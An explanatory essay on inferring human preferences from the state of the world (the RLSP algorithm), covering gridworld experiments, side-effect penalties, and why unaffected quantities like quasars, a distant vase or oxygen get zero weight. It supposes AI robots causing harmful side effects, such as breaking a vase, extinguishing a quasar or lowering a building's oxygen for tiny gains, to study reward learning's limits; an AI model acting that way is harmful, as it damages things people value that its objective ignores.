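# Limits of inferring human preferences from the state of the world

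## How a robot can infer preferences from an intact vase

State-based preference inference means working out what people want from the current state of the world, without watching them act or asking them. It is a branch of reward learning, the area of AI research that tries to derive a machine's objective from evidence about people instead of having someone write it all by hand. Most reward learning methods need a person to do something for the machine's benefit, such as demonstrating a task or picking the better of two attempts. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) identified a source of evidence that requires no extra effort from the person. By the time a robot arrives in a home, people have been acting there for years, and many things are the way they are because somebody wanted them that way.

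People make such inferences all the time. A visitor who finds an elaborate house of cards in a room will start to move carefully. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, explain that the visitor can tell somebody put a great deal of effort into stacking the cards, and would not have done so without caring about the result. Past experience is an unlikely explanation, because hardly anyone has met a giant house of cards before, and so is instinct, because hunter-gatherers did not meet any either. Work on tidying robots now uses a version of this idea. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark in which a robot decides where new objects belong partly from where a user's other objects already sit.

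### Alice's room

Alice asks her robot to go to the purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to mention it. If a programmer turns her request into an objective that rewards the robot only while it is at the purple door, the best plan goes straight through the vase. The robot can predict that the vase will break, but its objective doesn't penalize that.

The vase example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but the list of things to penalize has no obvious end. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) lists things a robot waiter should avoid, including getting oil on the clean furniture and toppling a cabinet of wine bottles. People forget to mention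 these preferences because they are so used to having them satisfied. Looking at the room might therefore help, because it already satisfies the preferences that Alice overlooks for this reason.

Shah and colleagues model the room as a gridworld, a board of squares on which a figure moves one square at a time. A state fully describes the room at one moment, including where the figure stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the figure can do in one step, such as moving to an adjacent square or staying put. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Under this room's dynamics, walking into the vase breaks it and no later action mends it.

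A feature is a measured property of a state. The room has features for the number of broken vases, for standing on a carpet and for being at each door. A reward function gives every state a score. Here the score is a weighted sum, r(s) = θ · f(s), where f(s) is the list of feature values and θ is the list of reward weights, which represent how much a person values each feature. If a person's weights are +1 for being at the purple door and −5 for each broken vase, a state where she is at that door and one vase is broken scores −4. Alice's instruction amounts to a specified reward, which is the possibly incomplete reward that a person explicitly gives the robot. It has a positive weight on the purple door and zero on everything else, which is wrong for broken vases.

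The robot first observes the world in state s0. By then, Alice has acted for T steps, none of which the robot saw. T is called the planning horizon.

Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that a robot can infer from the unbroken vase that Alice wants it whole. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it by now. If she had been indifferent, she would probably have broken it too, because it stands where people walk. This argument doesn't work for the carpet, because walking on it changes nothing that the robot can later see. The room would look the same whatever Alice thought of carpets.

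### From a room to a probability

The word "probably" is the weak point in that argument. To quantify it, Shah and colleagues built an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It adapts inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary IRL the robot observes a whole sequence of states and actions, whereas in RLSP it observes only the last state. Even with the whole sequence, many different reward functions fit the observations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

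The robot needs a model of how Alice acts to estimate how probable any past is. RLSP assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better actions more often. Her probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value, the reward she collects now plus what she can expect to collect over the remaining steps. Given two actions, she picks the better one about 52% of the time if their values differ by 0.1, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 5.

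Without this noise, the model would treat Alice as a perfect optimiser. A single mistake in her past would then have probability zero under her true reward, and the robot would rule that reward out. Gleave and Toyer stress that this matters when modelling people, who often stray from the best action in complicated tasks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same rule differently, as the model that assumes the least about a person beyond their settling, on average, for an option close enough to the best.

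The probability of a single past is then a product. Take the probability of the state in which Alice began. For every step after that, multiply by the probability that she would choose the action in question, and by the probability that the dynamics would lead from there to the next state. Only her choices depend on θ. Since the robot does not know which past occurred, it adds up all those that lead to the room it sees, and the total is the likelihood of θ:

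p(s0 | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over every past of T steps that ends in s0

Suppose Alice crosses the room ten times, each time choosing between two routes that are equally good except that one goes through the vase. If she is indifferent to the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the vase has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten crossings. If she dislikes broken vases enough that the values of the two routes differ by 5, the chance is about 94%. Seeing the vase intact should therefore multiply the robot's odds that Alice is careful rather than indifferent by more than 900. After a single crossing, the two probabilities would be 50% and 99%, and an intact vase would only about double those odds.

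### Climbing towards the best explanation

RLSP looks for the weights that make s0 most probable. It works with the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks in the same place and is easier to handle, and it climbs by gradient ascent. That is, it starts from a guess, computes for each weight whether raising or lowering it would make s0 more probable, moves all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats. In a world without chance events, the direction of each step is

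∇θ ln p(s0 | θ) = E_past[ Σt f(st) ] − E_free[ Σt f(st) ]

Both terms are averages of feature totals, such as the number of steps spent with a broken vase in the room. E_past averages over the pasts that end in s0, weighted by their probability given s0 and the current guess. E_free averages over what Alice would do from the same starting points if the current guess were right, whether or not she ends up in s0. When the outcomes of actions are partly random, Shah and colleagues include a correction, because Alice chose each action before she knew which state would follow.

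*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the gradient as a movement towards "what the human must have done" and away from what she would do under the guessed reward. In its vase example, suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. Every reconstructed past has to end with a whole vase, so none of them contains a broken one. The free simulations contain many broken vases, because an Alice with those weights breaks them. The difference between the averages is therefore negative for the broken-vase feature, and its weight falls. Once the simulated Alice leaves vases alone about as reliably as the real one must have done, the averages agree and the gradient is zero.

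The number of possible pasts grows very quickly with their length. With five actions to choose from, there are about 95 trillion action sequences of 20 steps. RLSP avoids listing them by using dynamic programming, which works through time one step at a time and stores, for every state, the probability of being there and a running total for the gradient. Pasts that pass through the same state share the calculation from then on. The program must still be able to list every state, so this only works in small worlds. Deep RLSP, the 2021 successor, uses neural networks to avoid this limit.

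The robot also needs a prior, which describes its beliefs about the weights before it looks at the room. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. This adds a term to the gradient that pulls every weight back towards zero, more strongly the further the weight has moved. A weight therefore stays large only if the evidence supports it, and a feature's weight stays at zero if s0 provides no evidence about it.

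That zero can mean either that Alice does not care about the feature or that the robot has no evidence either way. RLSP returns only a single best value for each weight, the peak of the posterior (the robot's beliefs after it has taken s0 into account). The width of the posterior would distinguish the two cases. Shah and colleagues also wrote a sampling version that estimates the whole posterior, but it was slower and noisier in early trials, and they did not develop it further.

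### Effort as evidence

Shah and Krasheninnikov explain why the method should work by describing an algorithm that nobody could run. It would simulate what Alice would do under every possible reward function and keep the functions that lead to the observed room. If some feature of the room takes effort to produce, it will be missing under the vast majority of reward functions, so the ones the algorithm keeps must give Alice a reason to make that effort. That makes the feature evidence of a preference. Features that take no effort aren't evidence, since they will appear under most reward functions, including many that don't reward them.

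"Effort" here includes Alice walking around the vase without ever touching it. This counts as effort because relatively few of the ways she could have behaved would have left the vase intact. The state s0 is evidence about a weight only to the extent that the likelihood, p(s0 | θ), changes with that weight. If the likelihood is flat, the posterior equals the prior.

Jeon and colleagues treat the observed state as something the person chose, without meaning to communicate anything, from a set of available options called the choice set. Shoes in a neat row at the entrance are informative because they could have been lying anywhere. In another example, people can reach a goal by a paved path or across a carpet that takes footprints. The carpet is pristine, so the people must have been avoiding it. Alice's carpet supports no such conclusion, and the only difference is in the dynamics, since her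 carpet does not take footprints. A robot that mistook one carpet for the other would draw the wrong conclusion about the people. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may also get an implicit choice set wrong, because it never observes the set directly.

### Comparison with penalties on change

A simpler way to protect the vase is to tell the robot to change as little as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already raised the idea of penalising "change to the environment", and any method of inferring preferences from the state of a room ought to do better than that. Shah and colleagues compare RLSP with two penalties of this kind.

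The cruder one penalises any deviation from s0. The robot measures the distance between the features of the present state and the features of s0, multiplies it by a constant, and subtracts the result from the specified reward. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign, so the constant has to be negative for it to work as a penalty.)

The other penalises lost reachability. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the measure by going through every state s in the set S of possible states and asking how easily the robot could still get there. If R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x, st is the present state and s′t is the state the world would be in had the robot done nothing, the penalty is

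d(st; s′t) = (1/|S|) Σs max( R(s′t; s) − R(st; s), 0 )

The robot receives a penalty for each state that its actions have made harder to reach, and no reward for states they have made easier to reach. In the version that Shah and colleagues use, R does not depend on how long it takes to reach a state, so the robot is penalized only for making states permanently unreachable. Breaking the vase brings a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

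In the main comparison, the RLSP robot knows Alice's starting state. If it maximised only the inferred reward, it would often stand still, because that reward tends to rate s0 as highly as any other state. It therefore maximises the inferred reward plus a multiple of the specified one. The researchers designed small gridworlds to bring out particular properties of RLSP, chose the features by hand, and tuned the trade-off between the two rewards for each method. They report the signs of the inferred weights and what the robot did, but not the weights' magnitudes. The results are good evidence about how the inference behaves when its assumptions hold, but very little evidence about how often they would hold in a house.

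In the vase room, all three methods get the robot to the purple door without breaking the vase. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, but it also wrongly infers a small positive weight on carpets. Most paths from Alice's starting point to the door at the top cross a carpet, so when both ends of her walk are fixed, the few possible pasts tend to include a carpet crossing. Shah and colleagues call this overfitting. When they withhold the starting state and let the robot treat all starting states as equally likely, the carpet weight drops to about zero. The weight on broken vases shrinks too, because in many of the newly admitted pasts Alice never had a chance to break anything, but the robot still behaves well.

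The toy train is a harder test. It runs round a fixed track and breaks if the robot steps on it. One feature records whether the train is broken, and each position it can be in has its own feature. The train's position in s0 is an accident of timing, but a robot with the deviation penalty tries to keep every feature as it found it. Because the train moves by itself, the robot immediately breaks it so that it stays closer to where it was.

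Krakovna and colleagues had described the same failure, which they call interference, in a conveyor-belt restaurant. A robot penalized for departing irreversibly from the starting state has a reason to take a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry customer can eat it. They attribute the failure to using the starting state as the point of comparison. The reachability penalty in the train room instead compares the world with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. The robot is therefore not penalized for the train's own movement but is penalized heavily for breaking the train, so it leaves the train alone.

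The RLSP robot walks over a carpet and avoids both the vase and the train. It infers negative weights on broken vases and broken trains but puts no weight on the train's position, even though that position changes constantly. The train would have been in the same place whatever Alice's weights were, so a preference about its position would not help explain s0. This is the effort principle applied to a part of the world that nobody arranged.

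Another weakness of penalties is that they discourage change, even though people ask robots for help because they want something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that goes out to buy coffee because making it would have too much "impact" on the water and the coffee maker. In a variant of the train room, the train stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery every ten steps, and each battery can be used only once. There were two batteries when Alice began, and one remains in s0, with the train still running. When the specified reward covers only the purple door, both penalties count delivering the battery as a side effect, so the train runs down. The RLSP robot delivers the battery, which serves both of the wishes it infers. It correctly infers that Alice wants the train to run, but it also infers that she wants fewer batteries, because that would explain the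 missing battery nearly as well.

The last environment considered here has no specified task. It has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice began and contains two apples in s0. Apples do not get into a basket on their own, so RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple, and the robot starts harvesting. Under either penalty the robot harvests nothing, because a penalty on change gives it no reason to start. RLSP can therefore infer tasks as well as prohibitions, though Shah and colleagues are unsure this is good, since a robot might carry out the task it inferred instead of the one Alice set. However, RLSP breaks a vase that stands far from any path Alice would have taken, while both penalties protect it.

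### What the method takes for granted

Misspecification is a mismatch between the robot's assumptions and how the world or the person really works, and RLSP is open to it in many ways. Its strongest assumption is that the robot knows the dynamics. Shah and colleagues note that without them, it is hard to tell whether a person produced some feature of s0 or whether it came about by itself. The robot then cannot apply the effort principle. If it did not know that trains move by themselves, it could conclude that Alice had put the train where it is. The robot also cannot learn the dynamics from s0, because a single state contains no examples of change.

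It also needs a good featurisation, the choice of which features a reward function may depend on. The designers of Alice's room could simply include a feature for broken vases. For real homes, researchers are still working out which features to include. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes that four constructs, including habitual convenience and semantic coherence, may be enough to capture how people think household objects should be arranged.

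RLSP assumes that one person, Alice, with a single set of weights, accounts for everything that people did to the room, whereas most homes have several occupants with different preferences. It also assumes that she acts on her weights, apart from random mistakes, and that those weights never changed. If she kept a vase safe for years but has recently come to hate it, the robot will still take the intact vase as evidence that she values it. The designer also has to supply T, the number of steps for which Alice has been acting. An intact vase is strong evidence after ten crossings and weak evidence after one, so two robots that look at the same room with different values of T can reach different conclusions about how much Alice cares.

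## Things people have not affected, from quasars to a distant vase

Alice's vase was informative because it could easily have been broken. People cannot affect quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. The sky would contain the same quasars whether people liked them, disliked them or never thought about them, so a robot that applied RLSP to the sky could not learn which of these is true.

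An unaffected quantity is a part of the world that people's past actions did not influence. A quasar is unaffected because nobody could have influenced it. A vase in a corner where Alice never walks is also unaffected, although she could have smashed it. RLSP learns nothing about people's preferences regarding the quasar and very little about their preferences regarding the vase, but it still returns a number for each that could be mistaken for a finding.

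### Why the quasar's weight cancels

Split the state into two parts, s = (x, q), where q is the unaffected quantity and x is everything else. The next value of q depends on its present value, and perhaps on chance, but never on what Alice does: P(q′ | x, q, a) = P(q′ | q). Suppose also that q adds a term of its own to her reward:

r(s) = u(x, q) + w · g(q)

Here g(q) is the feature (for instance, the quasar's brightness), w is the weight Alice gives it, and u covers everything else she cares about.

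RLSP works out how Alice behaves by starting from her last step. She has no future to consider at that point, so the quasar contributes w · g(q) to the value of every action. One step earlier, an action is worth the reward she collects now plus the average value of the states it may lead to. Different actions lead to different values of x, but they all lead to the same spread of values of q, so the quasar's contribution to that average is again the same for every action. RLSP summarises the value of a state as V = ln Σ exp(Q), summing over actions, and adding a constant to every Q simply adds that constant to V. The argument therefore repeats at every earlier step, and at step t

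Qt(x, q, a) = Ut(x, q, a) + w · Gt(q)

where Gt(q) is the total of g that Alice can expect from then on, and Ut is what the action would be worth if w were zero.

Alice chooses an action with probability exp(Qt) divided by the sum of exp(Qt) over all her actions. The factor exp(w · Gt(q)) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. If two actions are worth 2 and 5, she picks the better one 95% of the time. If a quasar adds 1,000 to the value of both, that probability is still 95%.

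Only Alice's choices make the probability of a past depend on θ, and her choices do not depend on w. So p(s0 | θ) is the same for every value of w, and its gradient in that direction is zero. The posterior for w equals the prior, provided that the prior treats w as independent of the other weights. (A robot that started out believing that people who look after vases also like quasars could learn about quasars from vases, but only because somebody had supplied that belief.)

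The correction for chance events in RLSP's gradient keeps the robot from inferring a preference from a rare quasar flare. If the quasar happens to be flaring in s0, every reconstructed past ends in a flare, while most free simulations contain none. Simply comparing feature totals would then push w upwards, and the robot would conclude that Alice likes flares. Shah and colleagues derived an exact gradient because the existing approximation was not good enough for their purposes. With the exact version, each step contributes zero to the quasar's gradient, whatever the quasar did.

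Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for a perfect optimiser. Their example is a mobile phone network whose performance depends heavily on how many customers turn up and what they do, which the operator does not control. If the reward contains a term that depends only on such factors, any policy that is best without the term is also best with it. Dietterich and colleagues want to discard the term because it adds noise that slows learning. Someone trying to infer the operator's preferences would want to recover it, but the theorem implies that the operator's behaviour gives no evidence of it.

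Watching Alice instead of inspecting her room would not help either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even an observer who knew a Boltzmann-rational person's complete policy, meaning her probability of taking every action in every state, could not detect several kinds of change to her reward. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Along any path these additions cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so they cannot favour one action over another. The quasar's term is a special case. If Φ(s) is minus the discounted total of w · g(q) that Alice can expect from s onwards, the average addition at each step is exactly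 w · g(q).

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a general condition for recovering rewards that depend only on the state. An observer who knows the whole policy can recover such a reward, up to an added constant, only if every quantity that varies between states has an expected next value that some action in some state can change. Including even one quasar in the state violates this condition, because no human action can affect it.

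Deliberate feedback has the same limitation. Jeon and colleagues consider a person in a gridworld with a rug who chooses between two paths to the goal. The robot learns something about the rug from the choice but nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) deals with a similar gap in robot training. People can correct a robot by moving its arm, but they cannot express some preferences about objects in the room that way. In the paper's method, the robot replays one fixed motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion never changes, only the object that the person moved can explain the edit. Alice could use this method to teach a robot about a vase she had never been near, but not about quasars, because she cannot rearrange them.

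### What a robot does with a weight of zero

When the likelihood is flat, RLSP returns the peak of its prior, which is zero, so the robot treats the quasar as something Alice does not care about. If the designer had centred the prior on 3, RLSP would have returned 3. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior on the specified reward, and found that this performed about as well as adding the specified and inferred rewards. This does not change the quasar's weight, because an instruction to go to the purple door also gives quasars a weight of zero.

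None of this matters while the robot, like Alice, cannot affect quasars. Skalse and colleagues distinguish between how ambiguous a source of evidence is and how much ambiguity a given use of it can tolerate. Many rewards can fit the evidence without causing harm if they all lead to the same behaviour. For a household robot, every value of w leads to the same behaviour, because the cancellation applies to the robot's choices just as it applied to Alice's.

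This becomes a problem when the robot can do something that Alice could not. For example, a robot might receive a reward of +1 for each unit of electricity it produces, and be able to produce an extra thousandth of a unit by a method that puts out a quasar. With w = 0, losing the quasar does not reduce the robot's reward, so the robot puts it out. It would do the same for a millionth of a unit. Keeping the whole posterior would not change this by itself, since a prior that is symmetrical about zero also averages to zero, though a cautious planner could use the posterior's width.

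In the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah warns that the inferred reward has a "status quo bias", a strong preference for the observed state. Shah also argues that the state of the world is particularly good evidence about what a robot should leave alone. But the bias extends only to features whose weights the evidence has moved, so a robot that is very reluctant to disturb Alice's vases can still be entirely willing to disturb the quasar. The change penalties discussed in the previous comparison do not have this gap, because they apply regardless of how the world came to be as it is.

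Ignoring unaffected quantities also helps make RLSP useful, as with the position of the toy train. But the calculation cannot distinguish unaffected quantities that people treasure from those they are indifferent to.

### Umbrellas and observatories

The proof removes only the part of the reward that depends on q alone. The rest, u(x, q), may also depend on q. People's responses to things beyond their control are often very informative about u.

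Alice cannot influence whether it rains. Suppose she loses 3 by getting wet and 1 by carrying an umbrella, and that rain itself is worth w to her, perhaps because she likes the sound of it. On a rainy day, going out with the umbrella is worth w − 1 and going out without it is worth w − 3. The difference is 2, so she takes the umbrella 88% of the time. On a dry day she takes it 27% of the time. A robot that finds a wet umbrella in the hall can therefore infer that Alice dislikes getting wet, but not that she dislikes rain, because w is the same whether or not she takes the umbrella.

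The robot can still infer part of the farmer's preference about rain indirectly. If the farmer waters the crops in dry weeks, the robot can infer that the farmer wants them watered, so it would have a reason to make rain if it ever learned how. But it can infer only the value of rain as a means to something the farmer can influence, not any value rain has apart from its uses.

Similarly, an observatory with a telescope pointed at a quasar took great effort to build, so by the effort principle it is strong evidence that people want to observe the quasar. A robot that inferred this would have some reason to leave the quasar alone, since nobody can observe a quasar that has gone out. But this protects only the quasars that somebody is observing, and only while they are observing them. The robot would also sacrifice such a quasar for anything that outweighed the inferred value of the observations.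 Nor is observing something reliable evidence of liking it. Astronomers track asteroids that might hit the Earth, but would prefer those asteroids to be on a different course.

### The vase in the far corner

People can reach most things in a house, but they affect some of them far less often than others. A gradual version of the proof covers the things they rarely affect. If w is 10 and one of Alice's actions shifts the expected total of g by 0.001, the value of that action changes by 0.01 and the odds of her choosing it change by about 1%. The likelihood is no longer perfectly flat, but a robot would need to observe a great many such choices to learn anything from it.

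Shah and colleagues built a gridworld to show the problem. Alice walks from the bottom left corner of a room to her goal. The vase is far from her shortest route but on the robot's path to its own goal. A robot that follows only the specified reward walks over the vase. A robot with either penalty on change goes round it, since the penalties don't depend on where Alice walked. The RLSP robot infers a weight close to zero for broken vases and breaks this one. This is the only environment in the main comparison in which RLSP fails.

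Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the result in terms of the likelihood. Any past in which Alice breaks the vase involves a long detour, so it is improbable and adds little to the total likelihood. The gradient leads to the same conclusion. At a weight of zero, the simulated Alice hardly ever goes near the vase, so the free simulations contain almost no broken vases, and the reconstructed pasts contain none. The two averages already agree, so the weight stays at zero.

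Even so, the intact vase carries a little more information than a quasar. If Alice had badly wanted it broken, she would probably have crossed the room to break it. The table gives the chance of finding each object intact under three assumptions about her. The first row uses the single crossing from the earlier example, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Object | Alice wants it broken | Alice is indifferent | Alice wants it whole |
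|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on her route, after one crossing | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Vase in a far corner | 10% | 99% | 100% |
| Quasar | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The intact distant vase is decent evidence that Alice does not want it smashed, but it is almost useless for telling whether she cares about it or is indifferent. The robot needs to know which is true when the vase is in its way.

In this experiment the robot knew Alice's starting position. When Shah and colleagues had it treat every starting state as equally likely, it avoided the vase. They note that it is counterintuitive for a robot to do better when it knows less. It does better because some of the pasts it now considers start at the purple door, and Alice's shortest route from there to the black door goes through the vase. If she had started there and didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it. The free simulations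 therefore now contain broken vases while the reconstructed pasts still contain none, so the weight on broken vases falls below zero. A slightly negative weight is enough, because avoiding the vase takes only a short detour.

Shah and colleagues describe this as a cure for overfitting, the same fault that produced the spurious carpet weight. That seems right but incomplete, because the improvement is partly luck. If Alice did start in the bottom left corner, the better-informed robot was right that the intact vase was almost no evidence that she cared about it. Its mistake was to treat the lack of evidence as a weight of zero. The robot with the uniform prior avoids the vase because it credits Alice with chances to break it that she never had. It would have done the same if she had been indifferent, because s0 would have looked the same. The error is harmless in this room because the true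 reward penalises broken vases, and a needless detour would have done little harm anyway.

Over months, a real Alice makes many walks, starting from every part of the room. A uniform prior over starting states may represent that history better than any single starting point.

In the other rooms, the uniform prior's effect depends on how it changes Alice's opportunities. The weight on the original vase shrinks, but the weight on broken toy trains becomes slightly more negative, possibly because some of the new starting points are closer to the train and give her more chances to step on it. In the apple room, the weight on apples in the basket shrinks, because the basket may already have held an apple or two when Alice began and she may have picked fewer than the robot previously assumed. RLSP still behaves well in all these rooms. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need not be especially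 careful in choosing this prior, but add that the finding may be specific to their gridworlds.

### How much an unbroken vase can prove

Let b be the probability that an indifferent Alice would have broken the vase by the time the robot arrives. The vase then survives her indifference with probability 1 − b. If she cares, it survives with a probability of at most 1. So the sight of an intact vase can multiply the odds that she cares, as against being indifferent, by no more than

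1 / (1 − b)

For a vase in a far corner with b = 0.01, the limit is 1.01. A robot that initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would move from 50% to 50.3%. For a vase in a busy passage with b = 0.5, the limit is 2, and the robot would move to 67%. The limit reaches 100 only when b reaches 0.99. For a quasar, b is zero and the limit is 1. No assumption about how Alice behaves when she cares can raise these limits, because they depend only on what she would have done if she hadn't cared.

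Repetition raises these limits. If an indifferent Alice has a chance b of breaking the vase on each of n occasions, the limit becomes 1 / (1 − b)ⁿ. At b = 0.5, seven occasions give a factor of 128. At b = 0.01, it takes 69 occasions to reach a factor of 2, and about 460 to reach 100. A vase that has stood for years in a corner that Alice visits once a week may therefore be quite good evidence. Shah and colleagues find the same tendency. When they make the robot overestimate how long Alice has been acting, it still correctly infers what it should not do, because longer survival is stronger evidence that she was being careful.

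The formula assumes that the occasions are independent, which is often doubtful. For example, a heavy sofa may shield the vase from anyone walking past, without the robot recognizing that it does. A thousand crossings are then no more informative than one. If the robot assigns probability k to the vase having been protected all along in some such way, then an indifferent Alice would leave it intact with probability at least k, however long she lived there, so the factor can never exceed 1/k. With k = 0.1, the odds can grow at most tenfold over any number of years. A robot that leaves such possibilities out of its model will become much more confident than it should.

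Exposure has to mean exposure to Alice's choices, too. A quasar has survived for an enormously long time, and none of that time counts.

### When a quantity comes within reach

An obvious reply is that people have no strong preferences about quasars, so a weight of zero is about right. It may be, but RLSP would also have returned zero if people had cared about quasars more than anything else, so the robot's answer lends the reply no support. And the argument covers every unaffected quantity, including some that people plainly do care about. Before 1959, when a Soviet probe crashed into it, no human-made object had ever reached the Moon. A robot examining the Moon in 1958 could have inferred nothing about whether people wanted it there, yet most people would surely have objected to its removal. (The atmosphere is harder to classify, since people need it as it is and have also been changing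 it.)

The better defence is that a household robot will never be in a position to remove the Moon. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about preferences that the world satisfies without human effort. They consider these of limited relevance to household robots but think they may become important for more capable AI systems. The problem depends on the gap between what the robot can do now and what people could do while they were shaping s0. In the far-corner room, the robot only had to walk where Alice did not, and even that small gap was enough to lose a vase.

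Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of data sources, evidence from one environment places essentially no constraint on what a learnt reward recommends in another wherever their dynamics differ. The theorem holds in full only if the reward for a step can depend on the state that follows, and RLSP's rewards do not depend on it. But RLSP has the same problem with the quasar's weight, which could take any value under the old dynamics and determines what the machine does under the new ones.

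Economists have long known a form of this problem. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's argument that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy will fail when the policy changes, because people will change their behaviour in response. To predict what they will do, one has to know what they want.

If people gain the new power as well as the robot, their behaviour can start to provide evidence about w. Once somebody can dim a star or move an asteroid, whether they do it depends on w, and the cancellation no longer holds. Cao and colleagues show that the behaviour of people with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine that reward, up to an added constant. But the theorem assumes complete knowledge of how people act in both environments, whereas RLSP has only a single observed state. It also assumes that the reward stays the same,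 and people may not have had any settled view about dimming stars until somebody could do it.

Restraint is weak evidence when a technology is new, because new technologies are usually expensive. Even people who would gladly use one mostly don't, so b stays close to zero until the price falls. The robot also has to wait, because if it gets the power first or uses it sooner than people do, it may destroy something before their behaviour can show that they wanted it.

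Finally, the robot has to count only the years in which people could have altered the quantity in question. Suppose they have had that ability for ten years, and an indifferent population would have had a 1% chance of altering the quantity in any one year. Finding it unaltered then multiplies the odds that people care by at most 1.1. A robot that simulated the past using today's technology, and assumed that people had been able to alter the quantity for a thousand years, would put that limit above 20,000. It would go from knowing nothing about the preference to being nearly certain of it, even though people could not have altered the quantity in 990 of those years.

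## Preferences shaped by the environment, from oxygen to carbon dioxide

RLSP learns about as little from the oxygen in the air as from a distant quasar, even though people die within minutes without oxygen and the quasar could go out without harming anyone.

Much of the world suits people because evolution adapted them to it, but the method assumes that it suits them because they changed it. For example, the air contained oxygen long before humans existed, and natural selection favoured ancestors whose bodies made good use of it. An environment-shaped preference is one that people hold because evolution or habit fitted them to their surroundings.

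Shah and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. Their case for RLSP combines two claims, that the world already suits human preferences and that people made it so. The atmosphere contains the oxygen people want, but people did not put it there. Shah and colleagues note that the atmosphere meets this preference "in spite of" human action, and that RLSP would therefore not infer it.

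### Oxygen and the missing effort

Normal air is 20.9% oxygen. According to the US Department of Energy's *Oxygen Deficient Atmosphere Hazards at DOE Facilities* (2021), people think less clearly and lose coordination at 16%, may suffer permanent heart damage at 12.5%, and lose consciousness and can die below 10%. A robot that removed about a quarter of the oxygen from a building's air would lower it to about 16%, impairing the occupants' thinking and coordination. RLSP gives oxygen a weight of zero for the same reason it gives the quasar a weight of zero, so a robot that relied on RLSP would remove that much oxygen for any gain elsewhere, however small.

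People do go to great lengths for oxygen where it is scarce. Divers carry it on their backs, and airliners have masks above the seats. As with the umbrella in the hall, a robot that saw this equipment could infer something about people's preferences for a quantity they mostly don't control. To do so, it would need a feature for the oxygen in the air a person breathes, and it would have to apply what it learned on aeroplanes to the whole atmosphere.

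Watching people in ordinary rooms would not help a robot learn that people need oxygen, and might mislead it. The Department of Energy quotes a warning from the US Chemical Safety Board that a person in oxygen-poor air "cannot sense that the oxygen level is too low" and may pass out after a breath or two. If a worker walked into such a room, a robot that assumes people mostly choose what is better for them would take this as slight evidence that the worker does not mind the low oxygen.

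### Carbon dioxide and the effort that people did make

In an AI Alignment Forum post with more background on the RLSP paper, Rohin Shah suggests that RLSP might infer that people don't care what the atmosphere is made of, or that they would like it to contain more carbon dioxide. He credits the point to the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, who made it when the project was just beginning. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI directs readers to the post in its notice *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019).

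A robot that infers indifference has found no evidence and returned its prior, which is a different error from misreading evidence as a sign that humans like carbon dioxide.

Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen so much since pre-industrial times that the increase could be misread as evidence of human preferences. The Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils* puts the pre-industrial concentration at about 278 parts per million (ppm). The World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives a global average of 426.8 ppm for 2025, or 153% of the 1750 level. The latest monthly figure in the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* is 429.12 ppm for July 2026, but it comes from a single observatory in Hawaii and can differ from the global average.

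The rise has also been speeding up. Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026) reports that the concentration grew by 0.8 ppm a year in the 1960s, by 2.4 ppm a year between 2011 and 2020, and by 2.8 ppm from 2024 to 2025. Oksana Tarasova, a senior scientific officer at the WMO, attributes the latest increase to the burning of fossil fuels. Forests, oceans and wildfires also affect the yearly increase, so a robot would have to separate their contribution from people's.

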